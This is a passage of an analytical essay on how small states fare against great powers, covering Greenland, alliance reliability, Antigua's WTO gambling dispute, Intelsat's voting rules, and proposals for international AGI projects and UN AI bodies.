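A realist would say that Denmark conceded what American power required. It gave the United States permanent rights in exchange for an end to threats that the North Atlantic Treaty already forbade, and the United States faced almost no consequences for making them. Realists can also explain why Trump stopped short of annexation. The 1951 agreement had already given Washington most of the military access it needed, so owning the island would have added little security and had major drawbacks.

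An institutionalist would point out that Trump asked for ownership and received a wider version of an existing defence agreement. Because Denmark belonged to the EU, a threat against it also endangered American trade with 26 other countries. Keohane and Martin describe this kind of link between issues, although the EU supplied most of it here. NATO contributed a mediator, an existing agreement for the parties to amend, and the risk of losing the alliance.

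It is disputable how much the United States gained from its threats. The German Marshall Fund's *Sovereignty Not for Sale* argued after the January framework that it would be hard to discern any substantial American benefits, since Denmark and Greenland already had policies on several of the same issues. Denmark had been willing to allow more bases, and Greenland had proposed investment screening in October 2025. The final agreement goes further than those offers by giving Washington a say over exemptions for investors. It also binds a future independent Greenland, a term Greenland had no obvious reason to volunteer.

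Panama belongs to neither NATO nor the EU, and in the same period Trump refused to rule out force to regain the Panama Canal. Panama left China's Belt and Road investment programme and, in April 2025, agreed to let American troops train at Panamanian-run sites for three years. It kept the canal and gave up less than Denmark and Greenland did. The comparison with Greenland is rough because Panama faced milder pressure, but it counts against the idea that only alliance membership saved Greenland from annexation.

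NATO membership probably gave the United States more to lose by coercing Denmark. Denmark kept its territory and negotiated a settlement, but it had no protection from the threats and had to make lasting concessions to end them.

### How often allies keep their promises in war

Because Trump backed down, it is unclear whether Denmark's other allies would have fought for it. Political scientists' estimates of how often states honour alliance promises in wartime vary widely. Alan Sabrosky (1980) found that allies fought alongside their partners in only about 27 percent of the wars he studied between 1816 and 1965.

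Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell thought in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) that this figure was too low because many of the allies had never promised to fight in those wars. A treaty might apply only to an attack by a named country, for example, or require only neutrality. The researchers coded the specific obligations in each treaty and counted only wars from 1816 to 1944 that triggered them. By that measure, states kept their promises 74.5 percent of the time.

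Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018) extended the period to 2003 in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*. They found that states honoured about 50 percent of their commitments overall, but that the rate fell from 66 percent before 1945 to 22 percent afterwards. States honoured 41 percent of defence pacts and 37 percent of non-aggression pacts, but 74 percent of offensive alliances and 78 percent of neutrality agreements.

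Most of the difference between the two later studies comes from the added years, but some comes from revised data, since the rates differ even for the period before 1945. None of these figures measures how likely an ally is to help in a future war, though a rate of 22 percent would be alarming if it described NATO.

A potential attacker will usually leave a country alone if it expects the country's allies to fight, so no war will enter the data. Suppose there are 100 alliances, of which 80 would keep their promises and 20 would not. If attackers test 5 percent of the reliable alliances and half of the unreliable ones, there will be four wars in which allies help and ten in which they don't. Researchers would find that allies helped in only 29 percent of the wars, although 80 percent of the alliances were reliable.

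This selection may explain part of the fall after 1945. Nuclear weapons made it very dangerous to attack the superpowers' closest allies, so wars were more likely to test looser pacts. No state launched a full-scale war against NATO's European members during the Cold War, but the data don't count that success in the alliance's favor. The data also leave out threats that a state later withdraws, so Greenland would not count as either a kept promise or a broken one.

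## Antigua's gambling case against the United States

The World Trade Organization (WTO) can rule on complaints between its members, whereas NATO has no procedure for judging a member that threatens another. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 80,000 people, used the WTO to challenge American restrictions on online gambling. Antigua won the main ruling in 2005, but by late 2026 the United States had neither opened its market to Antiguan betting companies nor paid Antigua anything.

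### How a WTO dispute works

A government that thinks another WTO member has broken a trade commitment first asks for consultations. If these don't settle the dispute, usually within 60 days, it can request a panel, normally of three trade specialists. The accused government can block the first request but not the second. Until 2019, either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven people, three of whom heard each case.

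The full membership adopts the resulting report unless every member present, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Under the trade system before the WTO, adoption needed consensus, so the losing side could block a ruling against itself. WTO members gave up that veto in 1995, but the permanent members of the UN Security Council still have theirs.

The loser gets a "reasonable period" to comply, and a second panel can check whether it has. If it has not, the two governments may negotiate compensation, which is voluntary and usually means lower trade barriers elsewhere. If they don't agree on compensation, the winner can ask permission to retaliate by suspending some of its own commitments to the loser, up to the value of the trade it is losing. Arbitrators settle disputes over the amount. The WTO cannot impose fines or collect money.

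### The complaint and the rulings

Antigua had licensed online gambling companies to make its economy less dependent on tourism, and most of their customers were American. The United States tried to prosecute foreign companies that took bets from Americans. Antigua argued that the United States had opened this market by accepting foreign suppliers of "other recreational services (except sporting)" in the WTO's services agreement. The United States replied that nobody had meant to include gambling.

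The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) records each stage in USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*.

| Stage | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Request for consultations | March 2003 | No settlement |
| Panel report | November 2004 | For Antigua |
| Appellate Body report | April 2005 | For Antigua, on narrower grounds |
| Deadline to comply | April 2006 | The two sides disagreed about compliance |
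| Compliance panel report | March 2007 | The United States had failed to comply |
| Arbitrators' decision | December 2007 | Antigua could seek permission to retaliate by up to $21 million a year |

The Appellate Body agreed that the American commitment covered gambling, but it also accepted that the three federal laws were necessary to protect public morals or public order. The American defence failed only because another law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States had not shown that it treated foreign companies equally. Antigua's ambassador, Sir Ronald Sanders, therefore overstated the victory when he told the WTO, in a speech reported by IP-Watch (2017), that the Appellate Body had ruled out a "morals defense".

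The United States could have complied by letting foreign companies take remote bets on horse races or by stopping domestic companies from taking them. It did neither, and in October 2006 Congress barred gambling businesses from accepting payments for unlawful online bets. In 2007 the US government announced that it would withdraw its gambling commitment. WTO rules allow this if a government compensates the members affected. By December the United States had reached agreements offering the EU, Canada and Japan better access to other service markets, but it had reached no such agreement with Antigua.

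### From $3.4 billion to $21 million

Antigua asked to impose trade retaliation worth $3.443 billion a year. USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2007) put Antigua's loss at no more than $0.5 million and called the claim nearly four times Antigua's gross domestic product.

The gap between the two figures came partly from different assumptions about what compliance would have meant. Antigua assumed full access to the American market for every kind of online gambling. Two of the three arbitrators thought this unreasonable, because the Appellate Body had accepted most of the public morals defence, and assumed access for horse-race betting only. The third arbitrator disagreed.

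The data were poor, since Antigua's official statistics did not record gambling revenue. In their decision, published as the WTO's *United States* (2007), the arbitrators complained of being "on shaky grounds solidly laid by the parties". They made two estimates and adjusted both in the same way:

1. Compared with 2001, Antigua's income from American gamblers had fallen by an average of $304 million a year on a consultancy's figures, or $196 million on an estimate based on staff numbers.
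2. Some of that business had gone to rival suppliers in the region for reasons unrelated to American law. Removing this left $164 million and $128 million.
3. Horse racing made up about 11 percent of gambling worldwide, which reduced the figures to $18 million and $14 million.
4. American spending on race betting had grown by about 5 percent a year, which raised them to $23 million and $18 million.

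The average, rounded up, was $21 million. The third step removed almost nine-tenths of the estimated loss, so the narrow ruling on horse racing cost Antigua far more than the uncertainty in the data. But even before that step, the two estimates averaged only $146 million, a small fraction of what Antigua had claimed.

### Why retaliation hurt Antigua more

Countries usually retaliate by taxing the other country's goods or keeping out its services. Antigua bought about $180 million of American goods and services a year, which it estimated was less than 0.02 percent of American exports. Blocking $21 million of that trade would have affected less than $1 of every $40,000 that the United States earned from exports. That $21 million was about $260 for each Antiguan and 7 cents for each American.

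Antigua would also have had to replace what it stopped buying. If other suppliers charged 10 percent more, and the American companies had been making a 10 percent profit, each country would have lost about $2.1 million a year. That was roughly 0.2 percent of Antigua's GDP but a negligible share of the American economy, which was about 16,000 times larger. The American loss would probably have been even smaller, because the companies could have sold elsewhere.

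Antigua imported around $100 million of services a year from the United States, so in principle it had enough trade to retaliate against. But the arbitrators accepted that restricting transport, telecommunications or finance could damage the tourism Antigua depended on and harm its low-paid workers. They also declined to hold the lack of detailed trade statistics against such a small country.

They therefore let Antigua seek permission to suspend its obligations on copyright, trademarks, industrial designs, patents and trade secrets instead. Hamann notes in *Replacing slingshots with swords* that this was only the second such permission, after one given to Ecuador in a dispute with the EU over bananas. Suspending copyright is attractive to a small economy. An Antiguan website could sell American films without paying their owners, so Antiguans would get cheaper films while American companies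 lost income.

Keeping within the $21 million limit would be difficult, partly because the losses could be measured in different ways. Suppose the site charged $1 for a film that normally cost $10. If every download were counted as a lost sale at the normal price, the site would reach the limit after 2.1 million downloads. If the losses were measured at the site's own prices, it would take 21 million. American lawyers warned of uncontrolled piracy, and the arbitrators regretted that Antigua would not explain how it planned to stay within the limit. Other countries would also still have to protect the copyrights, so Antigua could not lawfully sell the films in most foreign markets.

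### What Antigua has received

The WTO's members gave Antigua the final permission in January 2013 (IP-Watch, 2013). Antigua has threatened to use it, most clearly in an ultimatum that expired at the end of 2016 (Jamaica Gleaner, *Antigua gives US new ultimatum in gaming dispute*, 2016), but has preferred to seek a settlement. In 2018 Sanders put Antigua's losses at $315 million, or $21 million for each of the fifteen years since the complaint, and said that no American offer had reached 1 percent of the damage. The American ambassador to the WTO replied that Antigua's demands were "extreme" and that the rules did not provide for monetary payments (Jamaica Observer, 2025).

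The ambassador was right about the rules. The arbitrators set $21 million as a ceiling on retaliation and did not order the United States to pay it, though newspapers often describe it as a debt. The lack of a payment order made it easier for Washington to refuse, but it did not excuse the failure to comply.

In June 2024 the American ambassador to Antigua was highly confident of a settlement (Antigua.news, *US Could Offer Concessions to Resolve Long-Standing Gaming Dispute*, 2024). Seven months later Lionel Hurst, the Antiguan prime minister's chief of staff, thought a settlement might take another generation. The United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026 (Wilkinson, *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming*, 2026). Many American states have legalised online sports betting by domestic companies, which makes the moral objection to Antiguan companies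 harder to defend.

Antigua may have held back from retaliation because it depends on the United States for much more than gambling revenue. Hurst called the United States Antigua's most important trading partner. The United States also gives eastern Caribbean countries duty-free access for many goods. Their WTO ambassador acknowledged this while urging Washington to comply with the ruling, according to Antigua News Room's *OECS calls for US to comply with WTO panel ruling*.

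In October 2026, Antigua's government yielded to American pressure on another subject, dropping a plan to support a UN resolution against the American embargo on Cuba. Prime Minister Gaston Browne said the State Department had warned that a vote for Cuba would endanger talks on visa restrictions affecting Antiguans, according to Radio Télévision Caraibes' *Antigua-et-Barbuda modifie son vote à l'ONU sur Cuba*. There is no sign that Washington has tied visas to the gambling case, but Antigua has to consider that it might.

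### Brazil's cotton case

Brazil complained in 2002 that American subsidies to cotton farmers broke WTO rules, and it won its appeal a month before Antigua did. The United States changed some programmes but not enough to comply. In 2009 arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate by $147.3 million a year for some subsidies, plus an amount that depended on other subsidies. Brazil calculated that it could retaliate by about $830 million in 2010, roughly 40 times Antigua's limit.

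In March 2010 Brazil published a list of 102 American products that would face higher tariffs, and said it would also suspend some intellectual property rights. American companies had sold Brazil about $26 billion of goods the year before, and many of them had reason to lobby Congress. Just before the tariffs were to take effect, the United States offered to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. The United States stopped paying in 2013 during a budget dispute, then settled the case in 2014 with a final $300 million and changes to its export credit guarantees.

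The WTO had not ordered those payments either. The United States paid to avoid retaliation while keeping most of its farm support, and Brazil accepted the money in place of full compliance. Brazil had leverage because of the size of its market, which can also give governments leverage over AI companies. Benin and Chad, poorer cotton exporters, had joined the case only as third parties and so had no right to retaliate.

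Costa Rica, which also lacked a large market, did better than Antigua. In 1995 it challenged an American quota on its underwear exports, and won on appeal in February 1997.

| Complainant against the United States | Favourable ruling | Compliance | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigua (online gambling) | Yes | No | None |
| Brazil (cotton subsidies) | Yes | Partial | Annual payments, then $300 million |
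| Costa Rica (underwear quota) | Yes | Yes, the quota lapsed a month later | None |

All three countries got a ruling from people whom the United States could not overrule. Whether they got anything more depended on how much the United States would lose by complying and what they could do if it refused. The United States lost little by letting the underwear quota lapse, particularly since the quota was temporary. Antigua, by contrast, wanted access to a market that Congress was trying to close, and it could do almost nothing to make refusal worse for the United States.

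### The record across all disputes

An institutionalist would object that Antigua's case is famous because it is unusual. Governments have filed more than 600 WTO complaints since 1995, and fewer than half have led to a panel report. They settled many of the others, and some lapsed. In 2007 Bruce Wilson, then head of the WTO secretariat's legal affairs division, reviewed the first twelve years of rulings and found that losing governments had complied in most cases. Complainants have sought permission to retaliate in only a small minority of disputes.

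That is good evidence that strong states often obey trade rulings even when nobody forces them to. They bring many complaints themselves, and they want others to comply when they win. But an overall compliance rate counts a dispute between the EU and Japan the same as one between the United States and Antigua. Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt found that rich complainants won more concessions than developing countries did, largely because they got more in settlements before a ruling. A small state that expects the other side to ignore a ruling may also never file a complaint, so its grievance would not appear in the figures.

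### How the United States stopped appeals

WTO members appoint Appellate Body judges by consensus, so any member can block an appointment. The Obama administration opposed the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and the first Trump administration blocked every appointment from 2017. In December 2019 the number of judges fell below the three needed to hear a case. The last judge's term ended a year later.

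American governments of both parties have complained that the Appellate Body's judges missed their 90-day deadline, treated earlier decisions as binding precedents and created obligations that members had never accepted. They particularly disliked rulings that limited American duties on goods sold at unfairly low prices. Some other governments share parts of this criticism but want the Appellate Body restored. On 25 September 2026 the United States blocked the start of the process for selecting new judges for the 100th time (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

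WTO panels still hear cases, but the losing side can now appeal to an Appellate Body that has no judges. Members cannot adopt the panel's report while the appeal is pending, and it stays pending indefinitely. In practice, this restores the veto that losing parties gave up in 1995. If Antigua brought its case today, the United States could block even a final ruling by appealing.

Brazil is at an earlier stage of a new dispute over American tariffs. On 24 November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel, as McLoone reported in *US Blocks WTO Review Of Sweeping Tariffs On Brazil*. The United States can object only once, but it can still leave the case unresolved by appealing if Brazil eventually wins.

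The EU, China, Canada, Brazil and other WTO members set up a substitute in 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members agree in advance to send appeals in disputes among themselves to three arbitrators from a pool of ten, and to accept the result as final. By mid-2025 it had 57 members, counting the EU and its member states separately. Britain and Japan had joined, but the United States and Antigua had not.

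The arrangement's arbitrators have ruled on few appeals. In 2022 they largely upheld a panel report against Colombia's duties on frozen chips from Europe. In 2025 they ruled partly against China in a dispute with the EU over patent lawsuits, reversing parts of a panel report that had favoured China. China's participation shows that a very large economy will sometimes accept binding appeals when the United States does not. A small state that joined would be assured of a final ruling in a dispute with any other member, but not in one with the United States unless the United States also agreed to take part.

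## Intelsat and proposals for a jointly governed AI body

In the WTO, a small state can complain about what a larger one has already done. Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, gave smaller states part of the ownership from the start. In 1964 the United States was the only Western country able to build and launch these satellites, but it let eighteen other countries own part of the network and vote on how to run it. In 1973 it accepted rules that allowed the other members to outvote it. Some researchers now propose a similar arrangement for advanced AI.

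### Why Washington wanted partners

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and sent the first person into space in April 1961. Two days later, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the answer was a moon landing and a global satellite network, because the United States was behind in space generally but ahead in communications satellites.

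AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, already planned its own satellite system. The satellites would have moved across the sky at medium altitude, so the system would have needed many of them and expensive ground stations. AT&T had little reason to serve poor countries because most calls ran between the United States and Europe. The US government wanted to reach those countries before they turned communist. It also preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations.

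In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with three directors appointed by the president, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. The US government began talks abroad only after that. It kept the UN and developing countries out of the talks, partly because they were likely to demand one vote for each country. It insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight to the Europeans.

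European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, but they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc and accepted terms that favoured the United States in exchange for a promise to renegotiate later. The first governments signed in August 1964, two years after Congress acted.

### Votes under the 1964 agreement

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave each member a quota that set its share of the costs and ownership and its number of votes on the governing committee. Negotiators based the quotas on international telephone traffic but also counted long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American quota because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

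| Member | Votes | Share of the estimated $200 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | $122 million |
| Britain | 8.4 | $16.8 million |
| France | 6.1 | $12.2 million |
| West Germany | 6.1 | $12.2 million |
| Canada | 3.75 | $7.5 million |
| Australia | 2.75 | $5.5 million |
| Japan | 2.0 | $4 million |
| Twelve smaller European members together | 9.9 | $19.8 million |

The committee decided ordinary matters by a majority of votes cast, so the United States could win alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, the charges and any large contract, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in all. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5 votes for several decisions about the first network, including contracts and launches.

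The Europeans could delay such a decision for 60 days, but after that the United States could pass it with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan, which together had exactly the 8.5 additional votes it needed. Britain, the second-largest member, had 8.4 votes, so its support alone would not have been enough. Nothing could pass without the United States, because the other members had only 39 votes in total.

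Newcomers could take up to 17 percent of the quotas, and existing members' quotas would shrink in proportion. At that limit the United States would still have had about 50.6 percent. New members could also weaken the Europeans, because once newcomers held about 4.4 percent, the United States could have reached even the higher threshold with their votes and those of Canada, Australia and Japan.

The committee made most of its decisions unanimously. Members may have compromised, or the smaller ones may have seen no point in forcing votes they would lose.

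### The rules of 1973

The promised renegotiation began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) created a board of about twenty governors, who voted in proportion to their countries' use of the network. No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the others divided any excess equally. If one member accounted for 52 percent of the votes on a board of twenty, each of the other nineteen would gain about 0.6 of a percentage point, a much larger proportional increase for a governor with 2 percent than for one with 10 percent.

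When the governors could not agree unanimously, an important decision needed approval from either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had.

Suppose the members must choose a company to build a satellite for the first network. The United States, Canada, Australia and Japan want an American company, and everyone else wants a European one. For the 1973 rules, assume a board of twenty on which the United States holds 40 percent of the votes and its three supporters together hold 10 percent.

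| Proposal | Under the 1964 rules | Under the 1973 rules |
|---|---|---|
| The American company | Fails at first with 69.5 votes, but passes after 60 days | Fails, with 50 percent of the votes and four governors |
| The European company | Fails, with 30.5 votes | Fails, with 50 percent of the votes and sixteen governors |
| The European company, if Japan changes sides | Fails, with 32.5 votes | Passes, with seventeen of the twenty governors |

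The United States could thus no longer push a decision through with a few allies or block one alone, though it could still block one if three other governors joined it.

Small members gained in other ways too. Up to five regional groups of small members could each have a governor, however much they had invested. All the investors met separately, with one vote each, to set general rules on charges and access. Comsat, which had both managed the network and represented the United States in it, stayed on as manager for only six more years.

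### Why the United States gave up control

The United States could have kept its majority indefinitely by refusing to approve the new agreement. The 1964 agreement had no expiry date, and its replacement could take effect only if governments holding at least two-thirds of the quotas approved it. The United States held more than half of the quotas.

Forethought's explanation is that the United States traded later influence over Intelsat for speed and early control. Early control mattered because the first decisions would settle which kind of satellite the world used, and the United States got the geostationary system it wanted. All sides expected the US technical lead to shrink, and Ikenberry's theory predicts that a leader in this position will share control.

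The United States also needed other countries to make the network useful. Each had to build a ground station or let someone else build one, and the international body that allocated radio frequencies gave every country one vote. Imposing a system on other countries would have spoiled the American propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which set up its own much smaller network, Intersputnik, in 1971. European technology was also improving, and Europe would have had more reason to build a rival network if the United States had rejected the new terms.

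A realist can fairly reply that by 1973 the United States already had what it most wanted, a network that had reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. But the United States had promised in 1964 to renegotiate, and it kept that promise when it could have stalled. It had reason not to stall, because it expected to keep dealing with the same governments over the same network.

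### What smaller members received

Ireland's quota of 0.35 percent came to about $700,000 of the estimated cost. In return, it became a part-owner of a network it could not have built alone, although its quota was too small for a committee seat of its own. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, could join the network, even a country that sent very few calls abroad.

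From 1973 every Intelsat user paid the same rate for the same type of service. This mattered most to poor countries on little-used routes. When competition later forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries, the rule against price discrimination meant poor countries paid less too.

Members also hoped their own companies would win contracts. Under the 1964 agreement, if bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, Comsat and the committee were to spread contracts among members roughly in proportion to their quotas. But a European company had to match the best American bid to benefit, and American companies had much more experience. The 1973 agreement replaced this preference with open international tendering.

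Intelsat's members had limited access to its technology. They could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own network. This right did not cover rockets, which would have helped a member launch satellites without the United States and could also have served as missiles. The United States thereby withheld the technology that mattered most to its military lead.

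### From shared network to private company

In 1964 Intelsat's members committed themselves to a single global system. The 1973 agreement kept that language but let members set up separate systems after consulting the other members. If a separate international system threatened serious economic harm to Intelsat, the members' assembly could only make recommendations. Europe and the Arab states built regional systems in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s.

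The United States also turned to competitors in 1984, when President Reagan declared that separate international satellite systems were in the national interest. This opened the market to private American companies. In 2000 Congress passed a law that would restrict Intelsat's business in the United States unless it privatised, and Intelsat did so in 2001. Forethought attributes the change largely to a loss of support among rich members. The Cold War had ended, so the United States had less reason to pay for influence in poor countries. A small intergovernmental body remained to hold the company to its promises of worldwide service.

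Small members enjoyed good terms for nearly three decades, but they could not keep Intelsat publicly owned once its largest member wanted to privatise it.

### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, based a proposal on this history. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The author presents the note as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

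The suggested founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of computer chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but the proposal leaves it out to make China more likely to join later. This suggests that having something valuable does not guarantee a small state membership when larger states bargain.

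The project would hire one or more companies to build the models, and members would need its permission for any other training run above a set size. Smaller developers could therefore lose the right to build a frontier model independently. Under the draft treaty, companies would be invited to become members only if they are worth more than $1 trillion, though others could buy shares.

The United States would receive 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. A further 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, and outside governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their equity. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds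 of the vote.

If all the equity carried votes, the United States, with 52 percent, would need nearly 15 percent more from others to make major decisions, about as much as all the other founders hold. But if companies bought the whole 23 percent as non-voting shares, countries would hold the remaining 77 percent, and the American 52 percent would carry 67.5 percent of the votes. The United States could then make major decisions alone, unless the rules counted the non-voting shares in the total. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought those shares.

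The note's main text prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree. With nine founders, any four could then block a major decision. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this requirement, even though the requirement would protect the smaller founders far better than their 15 percent of the equity.

### Promises to countries outside

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it verifiably refrained from large training runs and did not attack members. In return, it could use some of the project's models cheaply, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

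Half of the equity for these countries would be divided equally among them and the other half by population. If 180 countries qualified, one with a million people would get about 0.03 percent. On a profit of $1 trillion, that would be roughly $300 million, or $300 a person, a large sum for a poor country. But nobody outside the project could enforce the payment. Members would decide which countries were in good standing, and under the draft treaty the United States might be able to do so alone.

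The promise about sovereignty resembles the one that Ukraine received in Budapest, since outsiders would have to give up large training runs first.

### Inspectors, chip controls and an allied laboratory

LawAI's literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies. It warns that analogies with organisations founded decades ago may not account for how much world politics has changed, since governments now tend to adapt existing bodies or sign non-binding agreements. It also leaves open whether an AI body should decide by consensus or by majority, a choice that would determine how much influence small members had.

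The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets standards for civilian nuclear programmes, inspects them and helps countries use nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an AI agency with the same three tasks. The agency would not own any models. Companies would keep building them under national regulators, and the agency would check that each country applied the common standards.

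Critics object that inspectors cannot count software as they count uranium. Belfield answers that inspectors can monitor the training, because the largest runs need enormous data centres. He estimated that by 2030 one run might use as much electricity as a city of a million people. This argument holds only while progress depends mainly on computing power. If developers found ways to train strong models on far fewer chips, or on chips scattered across many sites, inspectors could miss those training runs.

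The IAEA's 35-member board usually decides by majority, and no country has a veto. But when a state breaks its obligations, the board's strongest step is to report it to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any penalty. An AI agency with the same arrangement could expose violations by the United States or China but could not punish them. Inspection powers may also take a long time to build. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but adopted its model agreement for broad inspections only in the early 1970s.

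The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires all members except the five nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA inspections. The five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline, and each of them can veto an amendment. An AI treaty that divided its members in the same way would let a few states build the most capable models and forbid everyone else to do so.

Belfield prefers a version based on chips. Countries that make advanced AI chips, or the machines and materials needed for them, would sell large quantities only to states that met the AI agency's standards. Any country could qualify, so the two classes would not be permanent, unlike those in the NPT. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country that lost its supply would soon fall behind. But he accepts that critics could call the division unfair, and expects that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and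 the United Arab Emirates might resent it. The agreement would give the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan real power. A small state that only buys chips could be cut off, but it would have nothing to withhold from a supplier that broke the rules.

Belfield's last model is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier AI systems together at heavily protected sites. He argues that it could be safer and more legitimate than separate projects run by technology companies or single governments. The Intelsat proposal is one way to organise such a partnership. Without agreed voting rights, allies would have only as much say as the United States chose to give them.

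| Model | Who could block decisions | Who would hold the models and chips | What a small member could do if the host or leading state ignored the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AI | The United States, and any four founders on major decisions if the founders' condition survives | The project, with half its computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries | A founder could try to shut down data centres. Other members could complain or leave |
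| Agency like the IAEA | No single member on the board, but any permanent member of the Security Council could veto penalties | The companies and governments that already own them | Ask for an inspection and publicise the findings |
| Treaty like the NPT | Each member of the privileged class could veto changes to the treaty | The privileged class, or the chip suppliers and approved buyers | Withdraw, and probably lose access to chips |
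| US-led allied project without voting rights | The United States | American agencies and companies, mainly at American sites | Withhold money, staff or supplies, if it has any that matter |

### A lead that might not fade

Nobody in 1964 expected communications satellites to make the United States permanently stronger than every other member, as AGI might. Forethought acknowledges that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses, but argues that Intelsat remains a useful model.

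It argues that even a small fraction of an enormous benefit is worth a great deal, so allies should be more willing to accept terms that favour the United States. But a larger benefit would also make governments worry more about how their gains compare with those of other countries.

Forethought is more convincing when it argues that the United States needs its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that no other supplier can currently replace. Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore demand real concessions, which the Europeans could not do in 1964. Forethought accepts that this advantage would shrink if the United States built its own chip industry or had already bought all the chips it needed.

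To address the military problem, it suggests limiting full membership to close allies and perhaps using AI to check that nobody uses the shared models for military purposes. Intelsat had an easier task because the United States could share telephone relays and keep its rockets and military satellites to itself. Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in a general-purpose model, since the skills that help it repair commercial software also help it attack an enemy's networks.

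Forethought also proposes physical safeguards against an American takeover. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt each model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and divide them among the founders. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

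These safeguards would give a small founder a protection that no member of Intelsat had. But the weights have to be readable while a model is running, so a government that controls the building might copy them then. It might also disconnect the switch. The other founders would have to notice in time and act together. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* raised the opposite problem, that a project with many members could hardly stop the technology from spreading. Dividing the weights would also help prevent theft, but researchers' know-how could still leak.

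The most worrying difference is timing. Like Intelsat, the AI project would begin under interim rules and settle the permanent ones later. With Intelsat, Europe gained by waiting because the American lead was shrinking. But under the draft treaty, the permanent rules could come as late as five years after the project develops AGI, when the United States might need its partners least. Forethought concedes that a leader whose dominance is growing may be less willing to give up influence later.

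Smaller countries might still join on these terms, because an AGI built by the United States alone could leave them with no say. But those that supply chips or chipmaking machines would do better to settle their permanent voting rights before construction starts, while they can still withhold them.

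## Small states in the UN's AI bodies and China's new organisation

AI has no equivalent of Intelsat or the IAEA yet, but governments have created three less powerful bodies for it. The UN General Assembly set up a panel of scientists and an annual forum in August 2025, and China and 28 other countries founded an organisation headquartered in Shanghai in July 2026. None of the three was designed to inspect frontier models or delay their release.

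### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Assembly set the terms for both UN bodies in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research on the benefits, risks and effects of non-military AI. It publishes a main annual report and shorter briefs on particular topics. The annual report must be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. The Panel's forty experts serve three-year terms as individuals, and their governments cannot instruct them. The Secretary-General nominates them after an open call, with no more than two from any country, and the Assembly appoints them. With forty seats, the Panel has no citizen of most of the UN's 193 members.

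The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a two-day meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups discuss how to govern AI. It takes no votes. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards.

In February 2026 the Assembly, where no state has a veto, appointed the Panel's first members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States gave up nothing by losing the vote, because the Panel cannot require American companies to hand over models, test results or accounts of accidents, and the Dialogue cannot impose requirements on anyone.

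Both bodies rely on existing UN staff and voluntary contributions, so a large donor could weaken them without winning a vote, as the United States has shown at other UN agencies. It is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the end of December. On 1 December it threatened to withhold money from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization over how the agency's Chinese head had appointed an inspector-general, according to The Straits Times' *US threatens to withhold funding from UN food agency over disputed appointment*. More than twenty other countries also objected, but the US threat mattered because the United States supplies 22 percent of the agency's regular budget.

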